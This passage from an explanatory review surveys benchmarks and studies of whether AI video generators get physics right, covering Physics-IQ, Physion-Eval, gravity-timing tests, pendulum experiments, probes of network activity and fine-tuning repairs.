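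A program then compares the generated seconds of video with the real ones. It marks the pixels that change between neighbouring frames, so a rolling ball leaves a marked trail, and calculates how much the marked areas in the two videos overlap. Three of the test's four measures are versions of this overlap, covering where things move, where and when they move, and where and how much they move. The fourth is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the two videos' pixel values.

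Even two takes of a real experiment don't match perfectly, since no two splashes are alike. Physics-IQ therefore treats the match between the two takes as the ceiling. If the generated movement overlaps with the film by 0.3 and the second take overlaps with it by 0.6, the model earns half marks on that measure. In the corrected version of the test, the score for one clip is:

score = ¼ × (o₁/r₁ + o₂/r₂ + o₃/r₃ + e_real/e_model)

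- o₁, o₂ and o₃ are the three overlaps between the generated clip and the film.
- r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the same overlaps between the second take and the film.
- e_model is the squared error of the generated clip, and e_real is that of the second take. The fraction is this way up because a smaller error is better.
- Any fraction above 1 counts as 1.

The final score is the average over 198 clips, multiplied by 100. The original formula averaged over the whole set before dividing, so some experiments counted for more than others.

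The audit also found that 69 of the 198 prompts were unclear or wrong. In one scene, a tennis ball hits a rubber duck, but the original prompt didn't indicate the ball's speed, so a generator had no way to predict how far the duck should move. Rädsch and colleagues argue that a person who reads the prompt and sees the first frame should be able to predict the outcome, but the wording shouldn't reveal it. They also found that 59 of the films contained movement unrelated to the physics being tested, such as a turning piece of apparatus, and excluded that movement from the scoring.

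They ran six models on both versions of the test:

| Model | Original Physics-IQ | Physics-IQ Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 (April 2026) | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

The formula changed, so the two columns are on different scales, but we can still compare the rankings. Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third. Removing the irrelevant movement hurt its result more than any other model's, which suggests that part of its lead had come from matching movement unrelated to the experiments. On the corrected test, a second real take would score 100 by definition, and even the best model scores far below that.

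Comparing a generated clip with real footage counts only one outcome as correct, and better prompts can't fix this. If the start of the video doesn't show which way a tower of blocks will fall, it might fall left in the footage and right in the generated clip. Both would be physically correct, but the generated clip would still score lower. The method can also be too lenient, since movement in roughly the right place earns credit even if the objects gain energy from nowhere.

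Sora 2's results show that more than physics can affect the score. In October 2025, shortly after its release, Sora 2 scored 42.8 on the original test in a single run, which would have put it first in the table. With the same prompts, it scored 13.5 by December and averaged 12.7 over four runs in April 2026. Rädsch and colleagues noticed that Sora 2 often moved the camera when the camera should have stayed still, and that their rewritten prompts reduced this. A moving camera changes almost every pixel, and Sora 2's squared error was more than eight times as high in April as in October. Much of the fall may therefore reflect a change in how the service handled the camera rather than a loss of whatever Sora 2 had learned about physics.

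### Asking people what looks wrong

People can spot a physical error in a generated video, such as a spoon passing through a bowl, without seeing footage of the correct outcome. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) is a large study of such judgements. It used 2,486 real videos that showed a clear physical process. About 70 per cent were third-person views of things like melting or colliding objects, and the rest were first-person views of people working in kitchens. Five video generators then produced their own versions from the first frame and a caption of each video, making more than 12,000 clips in total.

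Ninety annotators with degrees in science or engineering looked for physical glitches in these clips. Each clip went to two annotators, who worked separately, and a more senior annotator settled any disagreements. For every glitch, the annotators recorded the time to a tenth of a second, the type of failure, its severity and an explanation. They found at least one glitch in 83.3 per cent of the third-person clips and 93.5 per cent of the first-person clips.

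| Model | Third-person clips with a glitch | First-person clips with a glitch |
|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 | 73.8% | 96.4% |
| Sora 2 | 79.2% | 96.6% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1% | 92.0% |

Zhang and colleagues selected videos for visible physical interaction, so their error rate of 83 per cent of clips is probably too high for videos of, say, a person talking at a desk. But cutting, pouring and gripping are common actions, and a household robot would have to do all three. The kitchen clips are therefore the more relevant sample for anyone who wants to train robots in generated worlds, and the models did worse on them.

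"At least one glitch" also counts a brief wobble as much as a vanishing pan. Severity ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 3.1 for third-person clips and 3.3 for first-person clips, so the typical fault was more than a wobble. Not all the faults concern mechanics. In first-person clips, the most common types were breakdowns of continuity over time and objects that failed to persist, which overlap with the drift that affects interactive models. The headline rates also include any false alarms that the annotators raised, and there is no matching rate for real footage to correct for them.

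In a separate experiment that did include real footage, sixteen untrained viewers judged whether each clip in a mix of real and generated video looked physically realistic. The researchers had already checked that all the generated clips contained clear glitches. The score was the percentage of real clips that viewers accepted as realistic minus the percentage of generated clips that they accepted. For example, viewers who accepted 90 per cent of real clips and 60 per cent of generated ones would score 30 points, and perfect viewers would score 100.

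The untrained viewers scored between 25 and 37 points on third-person clips, depending on the video generator, and between 48 and 62 on first-person clips. Zhang and colleagues call this reliable detection, which seems generous for the third-person clips, where scores were much closer to 0 than to 100 even though every generated clip had a clear fault. Ordinary viewers evidently miss many errors, which helps explain why a physically wrong clip can still impress the public.

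People are also bad at noticing some kinds of error. They may see immediately that a ball has disappeared, but few could tell by eye that one fell at a quarter of the correct acceleration, especially since they are used to slow motion.

### Measuring a fall

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, measured falls directly. If we ignore air resistance, an object released from rest falls a distance h in time t according to:

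h = ½gt²

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, which is 9.81 metres per second squared on Earth. Multiplying both sides by 2, dividing by g and taking the square root gives the fall time:

t = √(2h/g)

A ball dropped from two metres should land after √(4/9.81), or about 0.64 seconds, which is about 15 frames at 24 frames a second.

If the ball in a generated clip takes 30 frames, or 1.25 seconds, to fall, rearranging the formula gives an effective gravity of g = 2h/t² = 4/1.25² ≈ 2.6 metres per second squared, about a quarter of Earth's. The model appears to have got gravity badly wrong.

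However, the clip doesn't come with a ruler or a clock. We can only measure the drop in pixels and the time in frames. If the drop is p pixels and takes n frames, then h = a·p and t = n/f, where a is the number of metres per pixel and f is the number of frames per second. Substituting these into g = 2h/t² gives:

g = 2·a·p·f²/n²

We can measure p and n from the video, but we have to assume a and f. If the scene is nearly four times as large as we assumed, the ball has fallen 7.7 metres, and 1.25 seconds is the correct time for that fall. If the clip represents slow-motion footage shot at 47 frames a second, the 30 frames cover only 0.64 seconds, which is the correct time for a fall of two metres. We can get any value of g by choosing a or f, so a single fall can't show that the model's video violates the law.

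A second ball in the same scene removes the ambiguity. Both balls start from rest at the same moment, at the same distance from the camera but at different heights. For the lower ball, h₁ = ½gt₁², and for the higher one, h₂ = ½gt₂². Dividing one equation by the other gives:

h₁/h₂ = t₁²/t₂²

Gravity has cancelled. If we write the heights in pixels and the times in frames, a and f cancel as well, because they are the same for both balls:

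p₁/p₂ = n₁²/n₂²

If the balls start 120 and 480 pixels above the ground, the height ratio is 1 to 4, so the ratio of their fall times must be 1 to 2. If the lower ball lands after 20 frames, the higher one must land after 40, whether the scene is a doll's house or a stadium, on Earth or on the Moon. If the higher ball lands after 50 frames instead, no choice of scale or playback speed can make the clip physically correct.

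An even simpler check is to compare how far the two balls have fallen at the same frame. If they start falling together, the distances should be equal until one ball lands. If the lower ball lands at frame 20 after falling 120 pixels, the higher ball should also have fallen 120 pixels by then. If it takes until frame 27 to fall that far, it is seven frames late. A 15-frame hover before a normal two-metre drop would produce the misleading 30 frames above, but it doesn't affect this comparison if it delays both balls equally.

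Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested six models by giving them a computer-rendered first frame and a prompt. They used 75 scenes for single falls, with drops of half a metre to four metres, and 50 scenes for pairs of falls. For the single falls, they assumed that the videos had the intended scale and frame rate.

| Model | Average effective gravity (m/s²) | Average lateness of the higher ball (frames) |
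|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 2.27 | 6.71 |
| Wan 14B | 2.18 | 2.22 |
| Hunyuan | 1.97 | Not given |
| Cosmos 2B | 1.85 | −2.77 |
| Wan 5B | 1.81 | −4.22 |
| Cosmos 14B | 1.51 | 4.03 |

On average, objects fell far too slowly in all six models' videos. Thozhiyoor and colleagues then tested whether each model was slowing motion by a constant factor. They calculated each model's average slowdown from 30 scenes and sped up the other 45 by that amount. For Veo 3, this raised the average gravity to 9.39 m/s², close to the right value, but individual clips still ranged from 1.26 to 29.11. Stating the heights and distances in the prompt didn't help either, and Veo 3's average fell to 1.63.

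Comparing two balls in the same scene leaves fewer alternative explanations for the errors, and the balls still fell as if under different gravity. With Veo 3, the higher ball landed nearly seven frames late on average, ranging from 42 frames early to 28 frames late in individual clips. With Wan 5B, it tended to land early.

The paper's conclusion that larger models did worse is too strong, however. The Cosmos results support it, but Wan 14B had a smaller average timing error than Wan 5B, with a much narrower range. On single falls, the two Wan models were about equal, since Wan 14B had a higher average gravity but a slightly lower median.

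Thozhiyoor and colleagues suspect that slow-motion footage in the training data is one cause of the error. They corrected some of it by training a small add-on for Wan 5B on 100 clips of single falling balls, which took about six hours on two graphics processors. Effective gravity rose from 1.81 to 6.43. The timing error for pairs of balls shrank to about one frame, although the training clips never showed two balls. The model may already have had a usable representation of falling that it applied badly, or the add-on may have taught it something new. Controlled training experiments are better suited to telling which.

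### Testing other laws

In *Principia*, the same researchers (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea from gravity to eight kinds of motion. They filmed pairs of objects whose movements are related in a known way. For example, two blocks of different mass should slide down identical ramps in the same time, and a solid cylinder should roll down faster than a hollow one of equal mass and radius. The dataset has 529 scenes, some of which were made by changing the backgrounds of others.

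For most of these tests, a clip's score depends on two numbers, F₁ and F₂, that should be equal:

score = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

If the two blocks arrive after 20 and 30 frames, the score is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. A clip gets 0 if the objects don't move in the right general direction. Real footage scored between 0.88 and 1.00, depending on the kind of motion, so small flaws in filming and tracking lower the score only slightly.

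Wan2.2-14B had the highest average score of the six video generators, at 0.419, followed by Google's Gemini Omni Flash at 0.409 and Veo 3.1 at 0.379. The other three, a smaller Wan model and two Cosmos models, scored between 0.148 and 0.205. Bad timing alone would produce a score of 0.42 only if one block took almost four times as long as the other. Much of the result therefore probably comes from clips that scored 0 because the basic motion was wrong or missing. In one test, for example, two balls roll into blocks, and the score is the share of clips in which the correct block travels farther. Guessing would score about 0.5, but no model scored above 0.08. In one Veo 3.1 clip, both blocks moved the same distance.

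All six generators scored about 0.8 on VBench, a common test of visual quality. The results show that a high score for appearance doesn't guarantee good physics. Thozhiyoor and colleagues go further and conclude that visual quality and physical accuracy are almost unrelated, but the visual scores are too similar to show whether the two tend to rise together. The original Physics-IQ study offers some support for their conclusion. Rädsch and colleagues summarise it as finding that visual realism had little to do with physical accuracy among models that included the first Sora, Runway and Pika.

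In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended measurement beyond mechanics with 40 tasks that also cover light, floating objects, melting, magnets, sand and surface tension. They used an image generator to make a first frame for each task, then had each of eight video models produce four clips per task, for a total of 1,280. Software tracks the objects and checks whether an expected physical relation holds. In one task, two pendulums have different lengths, and the square of the ratio of their periods should equal the ratio of their lengths. The software converts the relative error e into a score using the formula 1/(1 + e/0.2).

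If one pendulum is four times as long as another, it should take twice as long to swing back and forth. A clip in which it takes 1.8 times as long has an error of |1.8²/4 − 1| = 0.19, which gives a score of about 0.51 out of 1. A 10 per cent timing error thus lowers the score by almost half. The best overall result, 57.76 out of 100 for Seedance 2.5, is therefore useful for comparing models and tasks, but it doesn't mean that the model got 58 per cent of physics right.

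Scores vary widely between tasks. All eight models scored above 93 on a task in which water in connected vessels should settle at the same level in each. Gao and colleagues suggest that stable scenes like this are easier, and a model may do well in them by changing very little. The free-fall clips averaged only 26.6 overall, even though all of them passed a check that the scene was coherent. That check contributes up to 15 points, so the physics itself must have scored about 14 to 17 out of 100. The worst results came from a task in which a floating piece of ice with a stone inside melts. The stone should sink and the water level should drop slightly, but every model scored 0 for the physics.

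Many people would get the ice problem wrong, so failing it is weak evidence about everyday competence. A failure on free fall is harder to dismiss as the result of a trick question.

A measurement checks only the relation it was designed to test, so a clip could pass the pendulum task even if the strings move through each other. It also needs simple scenes and objects that software can track. *Principia* edited hands and supports out of the first frames, which leaves some objects hanging in mid-air. A generator's training data may include few videos that start like that.

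### How reliable are automatic judges?

Expert viewers are expensive, so many researchers instead ask a vision-language model, an AI system that can answer questions about images and video, to judge the physics. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with mixed real and generated clips, the best of ten AI judges scored 19 points on third-person clips and 10 on first-person clips. Untrained people scored at least 25 and 48 respectively. One of the judges, Gemini 3.0 Pro, missed 74 per cent of the third-person clips with visible glitches and 90 per cent of the first-person ones. Showing the judges more frames or giving them longer to reason made little difference.

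*Principia* includes a cleaner test, using videos from a physics simulator that deliberately break one law but otherwise look normal. The four judges labelled each of these videos, along with correct ones, "pass" or "fail". The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was right only 67 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was barely better than chance.

If a developer trains a video generator using an automatic judge that accepts nearly everything, the training does not reward better physics. Published scores from such judges may also be far too high.

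Measurement reduces the dependence on automatic judges but does not eliminate it. Gao and colleagues use a vision-language model to check whether each clip is coherent, and a clip that fails can score at most 12 points out of 100, however good its physics. Checking coherence is an easier task for the model than assessing physics. They cite a result in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88 per cent of questions about objects in generated videos, but only 65 per cent of questions about physics.

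Human judgments are an imperfect standard too. Gao and colleagues asked annotators to rate clips for physical correctness, and found that different annotators ranked 57 per cent of 917 pairs of clips the same way, with ties allowed. The measuring software matched a human annotator's ranking on 52 per cent of pairs, and a vision-language model that scored the clips directly matched it on 43 per cent. People can usually agree that a vanishing pan is wrong, but they have much more trouble deciding which of two flawed clips is worse. The software's modest agreement with them is therefore weak evidence against it. The software also gave an average score of 97.5 to 480 animations that Gao and colleagues had programmed to obey the relevant laws.

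### Have the scores risen?

A score of 0.42 on one test and 58 on another says nothing about progress, so only results from the same test count here.

The clearest sign of improvement comes from Gao and colleagues. Going by the publications they cite, three of the eight models they evaluate date from 2025 and average 28.8, while the other five date from 2026 and average 45.0. The two best models, Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax-H3, are both from 2026. But the models come from different companies and differ in size, so the gap doesn't measure how much any one line of models improved. The closest to a direct comparison is between Wan 2.2, which scores 35.7, and VBVR-Wan2.2, a later version built on it, which scores 37.8.

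In *Principia*, Google's Gemini Omni Flash scored slightly higher overall than the company's older Veo 3.1 (0.409 against 0.379). It did far better with sliding blocks (0.85 against 0.39) but far worse with falling balls (0.30 against 0.52). That looks more like a change in strengths and weaknesses than a general improvement at physics.

Newer models don't consistently score higher on Physics-IQ Verified. Grok Imagine Video is first, but HunyuanVideo 1.5 and Wan 2.2 beat Cosmos3-Nano, which came out in 2026. Sora 2's score on the original test fell from 42.8 to 12.7, which is a larger difference than any gap between models in the table above. A comparison of two generations of models could therefore go either way depending on the month someone ran the test.

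The evidence points to real but uneven progress, with the newest leading models ahead on the broadest test. It shows nothing like the steady improvement needed to extrapolate a date when generated physics will become reliable.

### Genie 4 and other models without a score

These five studies tested systems that turn a first frame and a prompt into a finished clip. None tested Genie 3, Genie 4 or Runway's GWM Worlds 2, and all five appeared before Genie 4. For now, the main evidence for Genie 4's physics is Google DeepMind's own claim, reported by The Indian Express, that the model can accurately simulate aerodynamics and collisions.

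The score for Gemini Omni Flash is the nearest available substitute for a Genie 4 score, since Genie 4 relies partly on Gemini Omni. But it is a poor one, because Genie 4 has its own video model and has to respond in real time, which could make its physics better or worse than Omni's.

Interactive models would in some ways be easier to test well. A tester could hold the camera still, use a text prompt to add two balls at chosen heights, and repeat the drop a hundred times from different heights. The developer couldn't select the clips, and the tester could compare the two balls without knowing the scale of the world or the speed of its clock.

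## Whether the models learn physical laws or copy examples

A video generator's error rate doesn't show whether it has learned the right rule, because it can get a scene wrong despite having learned the rule, or get it right without having learned any rule.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, found that the video generator HunyuanVideo could continue a pendulum's motion correctly but couldn't start it from a still picture. They trained it on clips of hanging lamps, then gave it a single picture of a lamp pulled 60 degrees to one side. In the resulting video the lamp stayed at that angle instead of swinging down. When they supplied two seconds of footage of a swinging lamp that ended in exactly the same position, the lamp went on swinging, and its wide swings took longer than its narrow ones, as a real pendulum's do.

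The opposite case is harder to spot because nothing in the video looks wrong. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall in a generated video because the model captures the dynamics of the scene, or because the prompt mentions a falling apple.

Researchers get further by testing a model on scenes whose relation to its training data they know. Suppose all the training clips show balls rolling at speeds between 1 and 4, and the red balls are always large and the blue ones small. There are then three kinds of test:

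- **In-distribution tests** use new clips from the same range, such as a large red ball at a speed of 2.3 that happened not to occur in training.
- **New-combination tests** put familiar features together in an unfamiliar way, such as a small red ball.
- **Out-of-distribution tests** go beyond the range of the training data, for example with a ball rolling at a speed of 6.

A model that copies the nearest training clip can easily pass the first kind of test but should fail the last, the out-of-distribution test. Passing that test is therefore good evidence that a model has learned a rule, but failing it is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because the model may have got the starting conditions wrong, as HunyuanVideo did with the lamp.

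### Simulated balls and blocks

The best-known study of this kind is Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They built simple two-dimensional worlds in which they controlled everything a model saw. The state z of such a world consists of quantities like the positions and velocities of the balls, and each video follows two equations:

z(t+1) = z(t) + δ·F(z(t))

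frame(t) = R(z(t))

F is the physical law, δ is the time between frames, and R turns the state into a picture. For a ball rolling at constant velocity v, F adds δ·v to the ball's position at every step and leaves v unchanged. The model receives only the frames, so it has to infer both the state and the law from them.

Kang and colleagues used three kinds of motion: a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball flying in an arc. They trained diffusion models from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million videos. The models were similar in design to Sora and had 22.5 million to 310 million parameters. Each model received three frames, enough to work out the velocity, and had to generate the rest. They measured error as the average difference between the velocity in the generated video and the true velocity.

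On in-distribution tests, using larger models and more data reduced the error almost to the limit of what could be measured. For the rolling ball, the error fell from 0.022 with the smallest model and least data to 0.012 with the largest model and most data. The measuring software alone accounts for an error of 0.010.

With speeds and sizes outside the training range, the largest model's error was 0.427, about 36 times its error within the range, and scaling did not reliably reduce it. A middle-sized model's error went from 0.433 to 0.328 and then to 0.358 as its training set grew a hundredfold. Kang and colleagues also tried a model with 456 million parameters on the rolling ball and saw no improvement.

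To test the models on new combinations of objects, the researchers used PHYRE, a simulator in which objects such as balls, bars and jars fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. The researchers kept ten combinations for testing and asked people to mark any generated video that broke physical laws.

| Model | Combinations in training | Training videos | Abnormal videos, familiar combinations | Abnormal videos, new combinations |
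|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| Large | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| Large | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| Small | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

This is the study's most encouraging result for anyone who expects scaling to work. Model size and the training set both mattered, but the number of videos rose with the number of combinations, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of those two. Kang and colleagues credit the variety of combinations, which seems likely because the model trained on only six combinations already did well on those six.

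### What the models copied

To see how the models went wrong, Kang and colleagues trained one on slow and fast balls, leaving out the speeds in between. When the opening frames showed a ball moving at a medium speed, it often sped up or slowed down until it resembled the training clips, although nothing had touched it. The problem shrank as they narrowed the gap between the training speeds. The models also handled missing speeds well in collisions if the training data surrounded those speeds.

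In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a model only on fast balls moving to the right, then tested it on slow ones. The balls in its videos still moved to the right, but too fast. After the researchers added mirror images of the training clips, a slow ball would occasionally turn round and roll to the left, which no law of motion would produce. They conclude that outside their training range the models imitate the closest training example, and call this "case-based" generalisation.

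The researchers also tested which features determine the training example a model matches. One model was trained only on clips of red balls and blue squares. When given the opening frames of a blue ball, it turned the ball into a blue square, and it made this kind of change in all 1,400 test cases. Colour therefore mattered more than shape. Colour also took priority over size in all 202 cases of another test. The full order, from most to least influential, was colour, size, velocity and shape. If commercial generators work the same way, this may help explain why objects in their videos so often change shape.

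The study shows that a larger network and more clips from the same narrow range don't produce a general law. It does not show that scaling fails when the data also become more varied, which is how companies scale their models. A network trained only on one ball at a limited range of speeds has little in its data to distinguish the rule that objects keep moving at the same speed from the rule that objects move at the speeds in the training clips. Internet footage includes cars, snails and footballs, so far fewer everyday situations fall outside the training range.

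### A lamp in an earthquake

Li, Wang and colleagues tested six video generators that had already trained on such varied footage. They added small layers to each model and trained those layers on 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training score measured only the accuracy of the video and had no term for physics.

The lamp in these clips obeys the equation

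θ″ + 2ζω·θ′ + ω²·sin θ = −(u″/L)·cos θ

- θ is the angle of the lamp from the vertical, and θ′ and θ″ are its rate of change and its acceleration.
- u″ is the sideways acceleration of the ceiling.
- L is the effective length of the pendulum, and ω² = g/L, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.
- ζ sets how quickly the swing dies away.

For narrow swings, sin θ is almost equal to θ, and every swing takes the same time T₀ however wide it is. For wide swings, sin θ is smaller than θ, so the pull back towards the middle is relatively weaker and the swing takes longer. If the lamp starts at angle θ₀, measured in radians, the time for a full swing is approximately

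T = T₀·(1 + θ₀²/16)

A pendulum one metre long takes about 2.01 seconds to swing back and forth once when released from 10 degrees, and 2.15 seconds from 60 degrees. This small effect of swing size makes a good test because it barely appears in the training clips. It accounts for only 0.74 per cent of the lamp's squared movement in training, and most of that comes from the 1 per cent of clip segments with swings beyond 45 degrees.

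After being shown two seconds of real swinging, five of the six models made wide swings take longer. Each model's median increase was between 60 and 132 per cent of the correct amount. The models might have copied the timing from the footage, so Li, Wang and colleagues replaced the footage with a false swing whose timing did not depend on its width. The effect became only slightly weaker.

The models also extrapolated beyond the training lamps, which had effective lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres. For lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, the best model, Wan, generated swings at speeds that implied the right length to within about 6 per cent. Copying the nearest training lamp would have given an error of 14 to 17 per cent.

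This contradicts the idea that video models can only imitate their nearest training example. Earlier training on varied video may explain why the result differs from that of Kang and colleagues. Li, Wang and colleagues also trained two networks on the lamp clips alone. On familiar cases, these had only about half of Wan's error, but they generalized beyond the training range in fewer than half of the tests. When the picture contained three lamps, these networks merged them into one, whereas all six pretrained models kept the lamps separate.

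That result supports scaling, with two reservations. Before fine-tuning, none of the six models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases, so scale had not been enough without thousands of examples of this system. Brief events also remained difficult. In a version with a block that rocks and hits the floor, the block should lose some of its rotation at each impact, but in Wan's videos it lost only about 31 per cent of the correct amount. An impact lasts only a frame or two, so getting it wrong adds very little to the training loss.

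Broad training followed by fine-tuning doesn't always work, either. In *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025), a fine-tuned version of the video model Cosmos often left objects hanging in the air after the researchers removed the ground, and it merged several objects into one mass before they touched. The paper's own simulator, which stores an explicit three-dimensional scene, handled both situations. The comparison comes from the competing simulator's developers, but floating objects are easy to recognise as errors.

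### Changing one quantity at a time

Another way to test whether a model has learned a physical law is to change one quantity and check whether the video changes accordingly. If gravity doubles, a ball should fall faster by a predictable amount, whatever else is in the picture.

In *PHYSWEEP*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested three older open models by requesting values of gravity from 1.6 to 25 metres per second squared, measuring the gravity in each clip, and plotting the measured values against the requested ones. A model that follows the request perfectly would give a slope of 1, and one that ignores it would give a slope of 0. Videos from an ordinary physics simulator gave a slope of 1.0001, so the measurement works. Within the everyday range of gravity, the three models gave slopes of −0.015, 0.070 and −0.025.

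In CogVideoX, the strength of gravity depended on the seed, the number that fixes the random noise from which generation starts. With one seed, falling objects accelerated at about 11.4 metres per second squared whether the prompt asked for 5 or 15. With another, they accelerated at about 7.1. Averaging over seeds would hide this pattern, because the results would look like a single, noisy default.

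The failure is only partial. Khanbayov and Kurban could measure gravity only in clips where the ball followed something close to the correct curve, and in some of those the fit was nearly perfect. CogVideoX could evidently produce constant acceleration, as the law requires, but the size of that acceleration was unrelated to the prompt. The evidence is also limited, because ten of the 18 combinations of model and experiment produced no usable clips, and the researchers could establish statistically that the response to the prompt was close to zero for only one model's falling objects.

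In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on ten models, including recent ones. They simulated 20 kinds of household accident, such as a sliding book that knocks a can off a table, and gave each model the first frame and a prompt that stated the gravity, friction and starting speed. To measure gravity in a generated clip, they replayed the scene in a simulator with many gravity values and took the value that best matched the clip.

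The models barely adjusted the motion in their videos to the gravity requested in the prompt. The correlation between requested and measured gravity was between −0.13 and +0.16, compared with +0.77 for correctly simulated videos. Even MiniMax-H3, the model with the smallest gravity errors, produced motion matching 11.8 metres per second squared when the prompt asked for the Moon's gravity, which is about 1.6.

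The study's paired tests don't depend on exact values. In one pair, a fast book tips the can onto a shelf and a slow book leaves it on the table. A model that always tips the can would be right half the time without connecting speed to the outcome, so a pair counts only if both videos are right. MiniMax-H3 was right in 67 per cent of single cases close to the point where the outcome changes. If its successes were independent, it would get both videos in a pair right about 45 per cent of the time (0.67 × 0.67). It got both right only 23 per cent of the time, which suggests that it often produced the same outcome whatever the speed.

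A large version of Wan with detailed prompts did best, getting 42 per cent of pairs right. But some of those prompts described the expected outcome. With prompts that left it out, no model got more than 12 per cent right.

Both studies mainly test whether a model connects a written request with motion. A model could have learned how things fall without learning what "1.62 m/s²" in a prompt should change, because few captions on the internet state the local gravity. Collecting more internet video would do little to teach this. That explanation fits the result for the book and the can less well, because "faster" and "slower" are common words. On that test, the large Wan model did much better than a smaller related model, which got at most 8 per cent of pairs right, so scale may help with this part of the problem.

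### Looking inside the network

Outsiders can't examine Sora's internal activity, but they can examine open models. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, did this with small versions of Wan, CogVideoX and LTX. They took existing clips, some of them physically impossible, and ran each generator backwards from the clip to the noise that would have produced it, recording the network's activity on the way. They then trained a linear probe, which is about the simplest possible reader of that activity:

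score = w·h + b

Here h is the list of numbers that describes the network's activity, and training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the score separates possible clips from impossible ones. A probe this simple can compute little by itself, so it succeeds only if the network has already arranged the information in an accessible way.

For Wan, the probe was right about 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with 71 per cent for a version of V-JEPA 2, a model designed to learn such representations. When Esmati and colleagues applied a probe to the compressed video before it entered the generator, it did no better than guessing. A decoder can rebuild the clip from the compressed video, so the information must be there in some form, but the generator's processing makes it easy for a probe to read. Other probes recovered a ball's starting position and speed almost exactly from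 two of the models, and nearly as well from Wan.

*LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. It compares how well a diffusion model removes noise from a physically possible video and from a matching impossible one, and counts the model as right if its error is lower on the possible video. Larger models tended to do better, although they still struggled with complex and chaotic motion.

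There is also evidence that generative models represent space. Thozhiyoor and colleagues cite several studies that recovered depth and surface orientation from such models, mostly image generators. Another study they cite found that diffusion models still put shadows and vanishing points in the wrong places.

These results are strong evidence that the models contain more than surface appearance, but they don't show that the models contain physical laws. A ball's position and speed are part of the state z in the equations above, and a network that has processed the whole clip could record both without having learned F, the rule that links one moment to the next. Many of the impossible clips show objects that vanish or change shape, and a network could detect these changes without having learned anything about forces. Esmati and colleagues caution that reading information from a network does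 not mean that the network explicitly represents physical laws.

The probes also give little support to scaling. Wan, the smallest of the three models, gave the clearest signal of whether a clip was physically possible. Esmati and colleagues suggest that wider networks spread this information among details of texture, but three models of different designs are too few to establish a trend.

### Repairing the way objects fall

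If a generator already contains usable knowledge of physics, a little extra training might bring it out. Thozhiyoor and colleagues trained an add-on for Wan 5B on 100 clips of single falling balls, which is a good test of this idea. The add-on made objects fall faster and also cut the average timing error between two balls from 4.2 frames to about one.

Faster falls would shrink the timing error even if the two balls still obeyed different laws. Going by the figures for single balls, the add-on made falls about 1.9 times as fast, which by itself would reduce the error from 4.2 frames to about 2.2. The rest of the improvement suggests that the two balls came closer to falling under the same gravity.

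The repair also carried over to cubes sliding down slopes and to 361 real videos of falling objects, but it reduced the average position error on the real videos by only 14 per cent. Gravity in individual clips still ranged from about an eighth of Earth's to well above it. Doubling the add-on's capacity did not improve the results further. Thozhiyoor and colleagues did not test thrown objects or collisions.

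The 361 real videos come from the earlier *PISA* experiments (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2025). In those experiments, training a generator on simulated drops and then rewarding it for accurate paths improved how it depicted falling objects, but there were limits to how well the improved model generalised. When Thozhiyoor and colleagues repeated a reduced version of the method with their own 100 clips, average gravity was 4.07 metres per second squared, compared with 6.43 for their add-on. *What about gravity in video generation?* (Le, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the motion measured in generated clips as a reward. Khanbayov and Kurban note that all this work covers one fixed law of gravity. A model could therefore learn that things fall at Earth's rate without learning how they would fall anywhere else.

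Li, Zhang and colleagues also varied the quantities. They fine-tuned a 5-billion-parameter version of Wan on 16 of their 20 kinds of accident and tested it on the other four. Its typical error in starting speed fell from 93 per cent to between 13 and 16 per cent, and its gravity error from 140 per cent to between 40 and 69 per cent. The four new kinds involved familiar objects and familiar ranges of gravity, friction and speed, so the test was of new combinations, on which Kang and colleagues had also found large gains. The fine-tuned versions still got at most 15 per cent of the paired outcomes right.

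These repairs suggest that the right examples can quickly achieve what size alone has not. They count against the claim that scaling alone will suffice, but companies can also add simulated clips to their training data.

### Folk physics and scale

Some defenders of video models reply that people don't use Newton's laws either. They catch balls and stack plates using folk physics, a set of rough expectations about how objects behave, and they make plenty of mistakes.

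Some of the criticism holds video models to a standard that people don't meet either. Kang and colleagues observe that scientists needed centuries to formulate the laws of motion, while a child can predict everyday events by combining past experiences. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that current video models capture regularities that go along with physical behaviour but don't enforce physical laws as hard constraints. People's expectations aren't hard constraints either, so the lack of such constraints can't alone rule out human-level intelligence. It would also be unreasonable to expect a model to tell a fall at 9.8 metres per second squared from one at 8 when most viewers couldn't.

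Folk physics includes the expectations that a ball stays a ball, that things fall when the floor disappears, and that a harder push has a bigger effect. Some of the models failed on these points. None of these studies gave the same tasks to people, but an adult would be very unlikely to expect a blue ball to become a square because the other blue things were squares.

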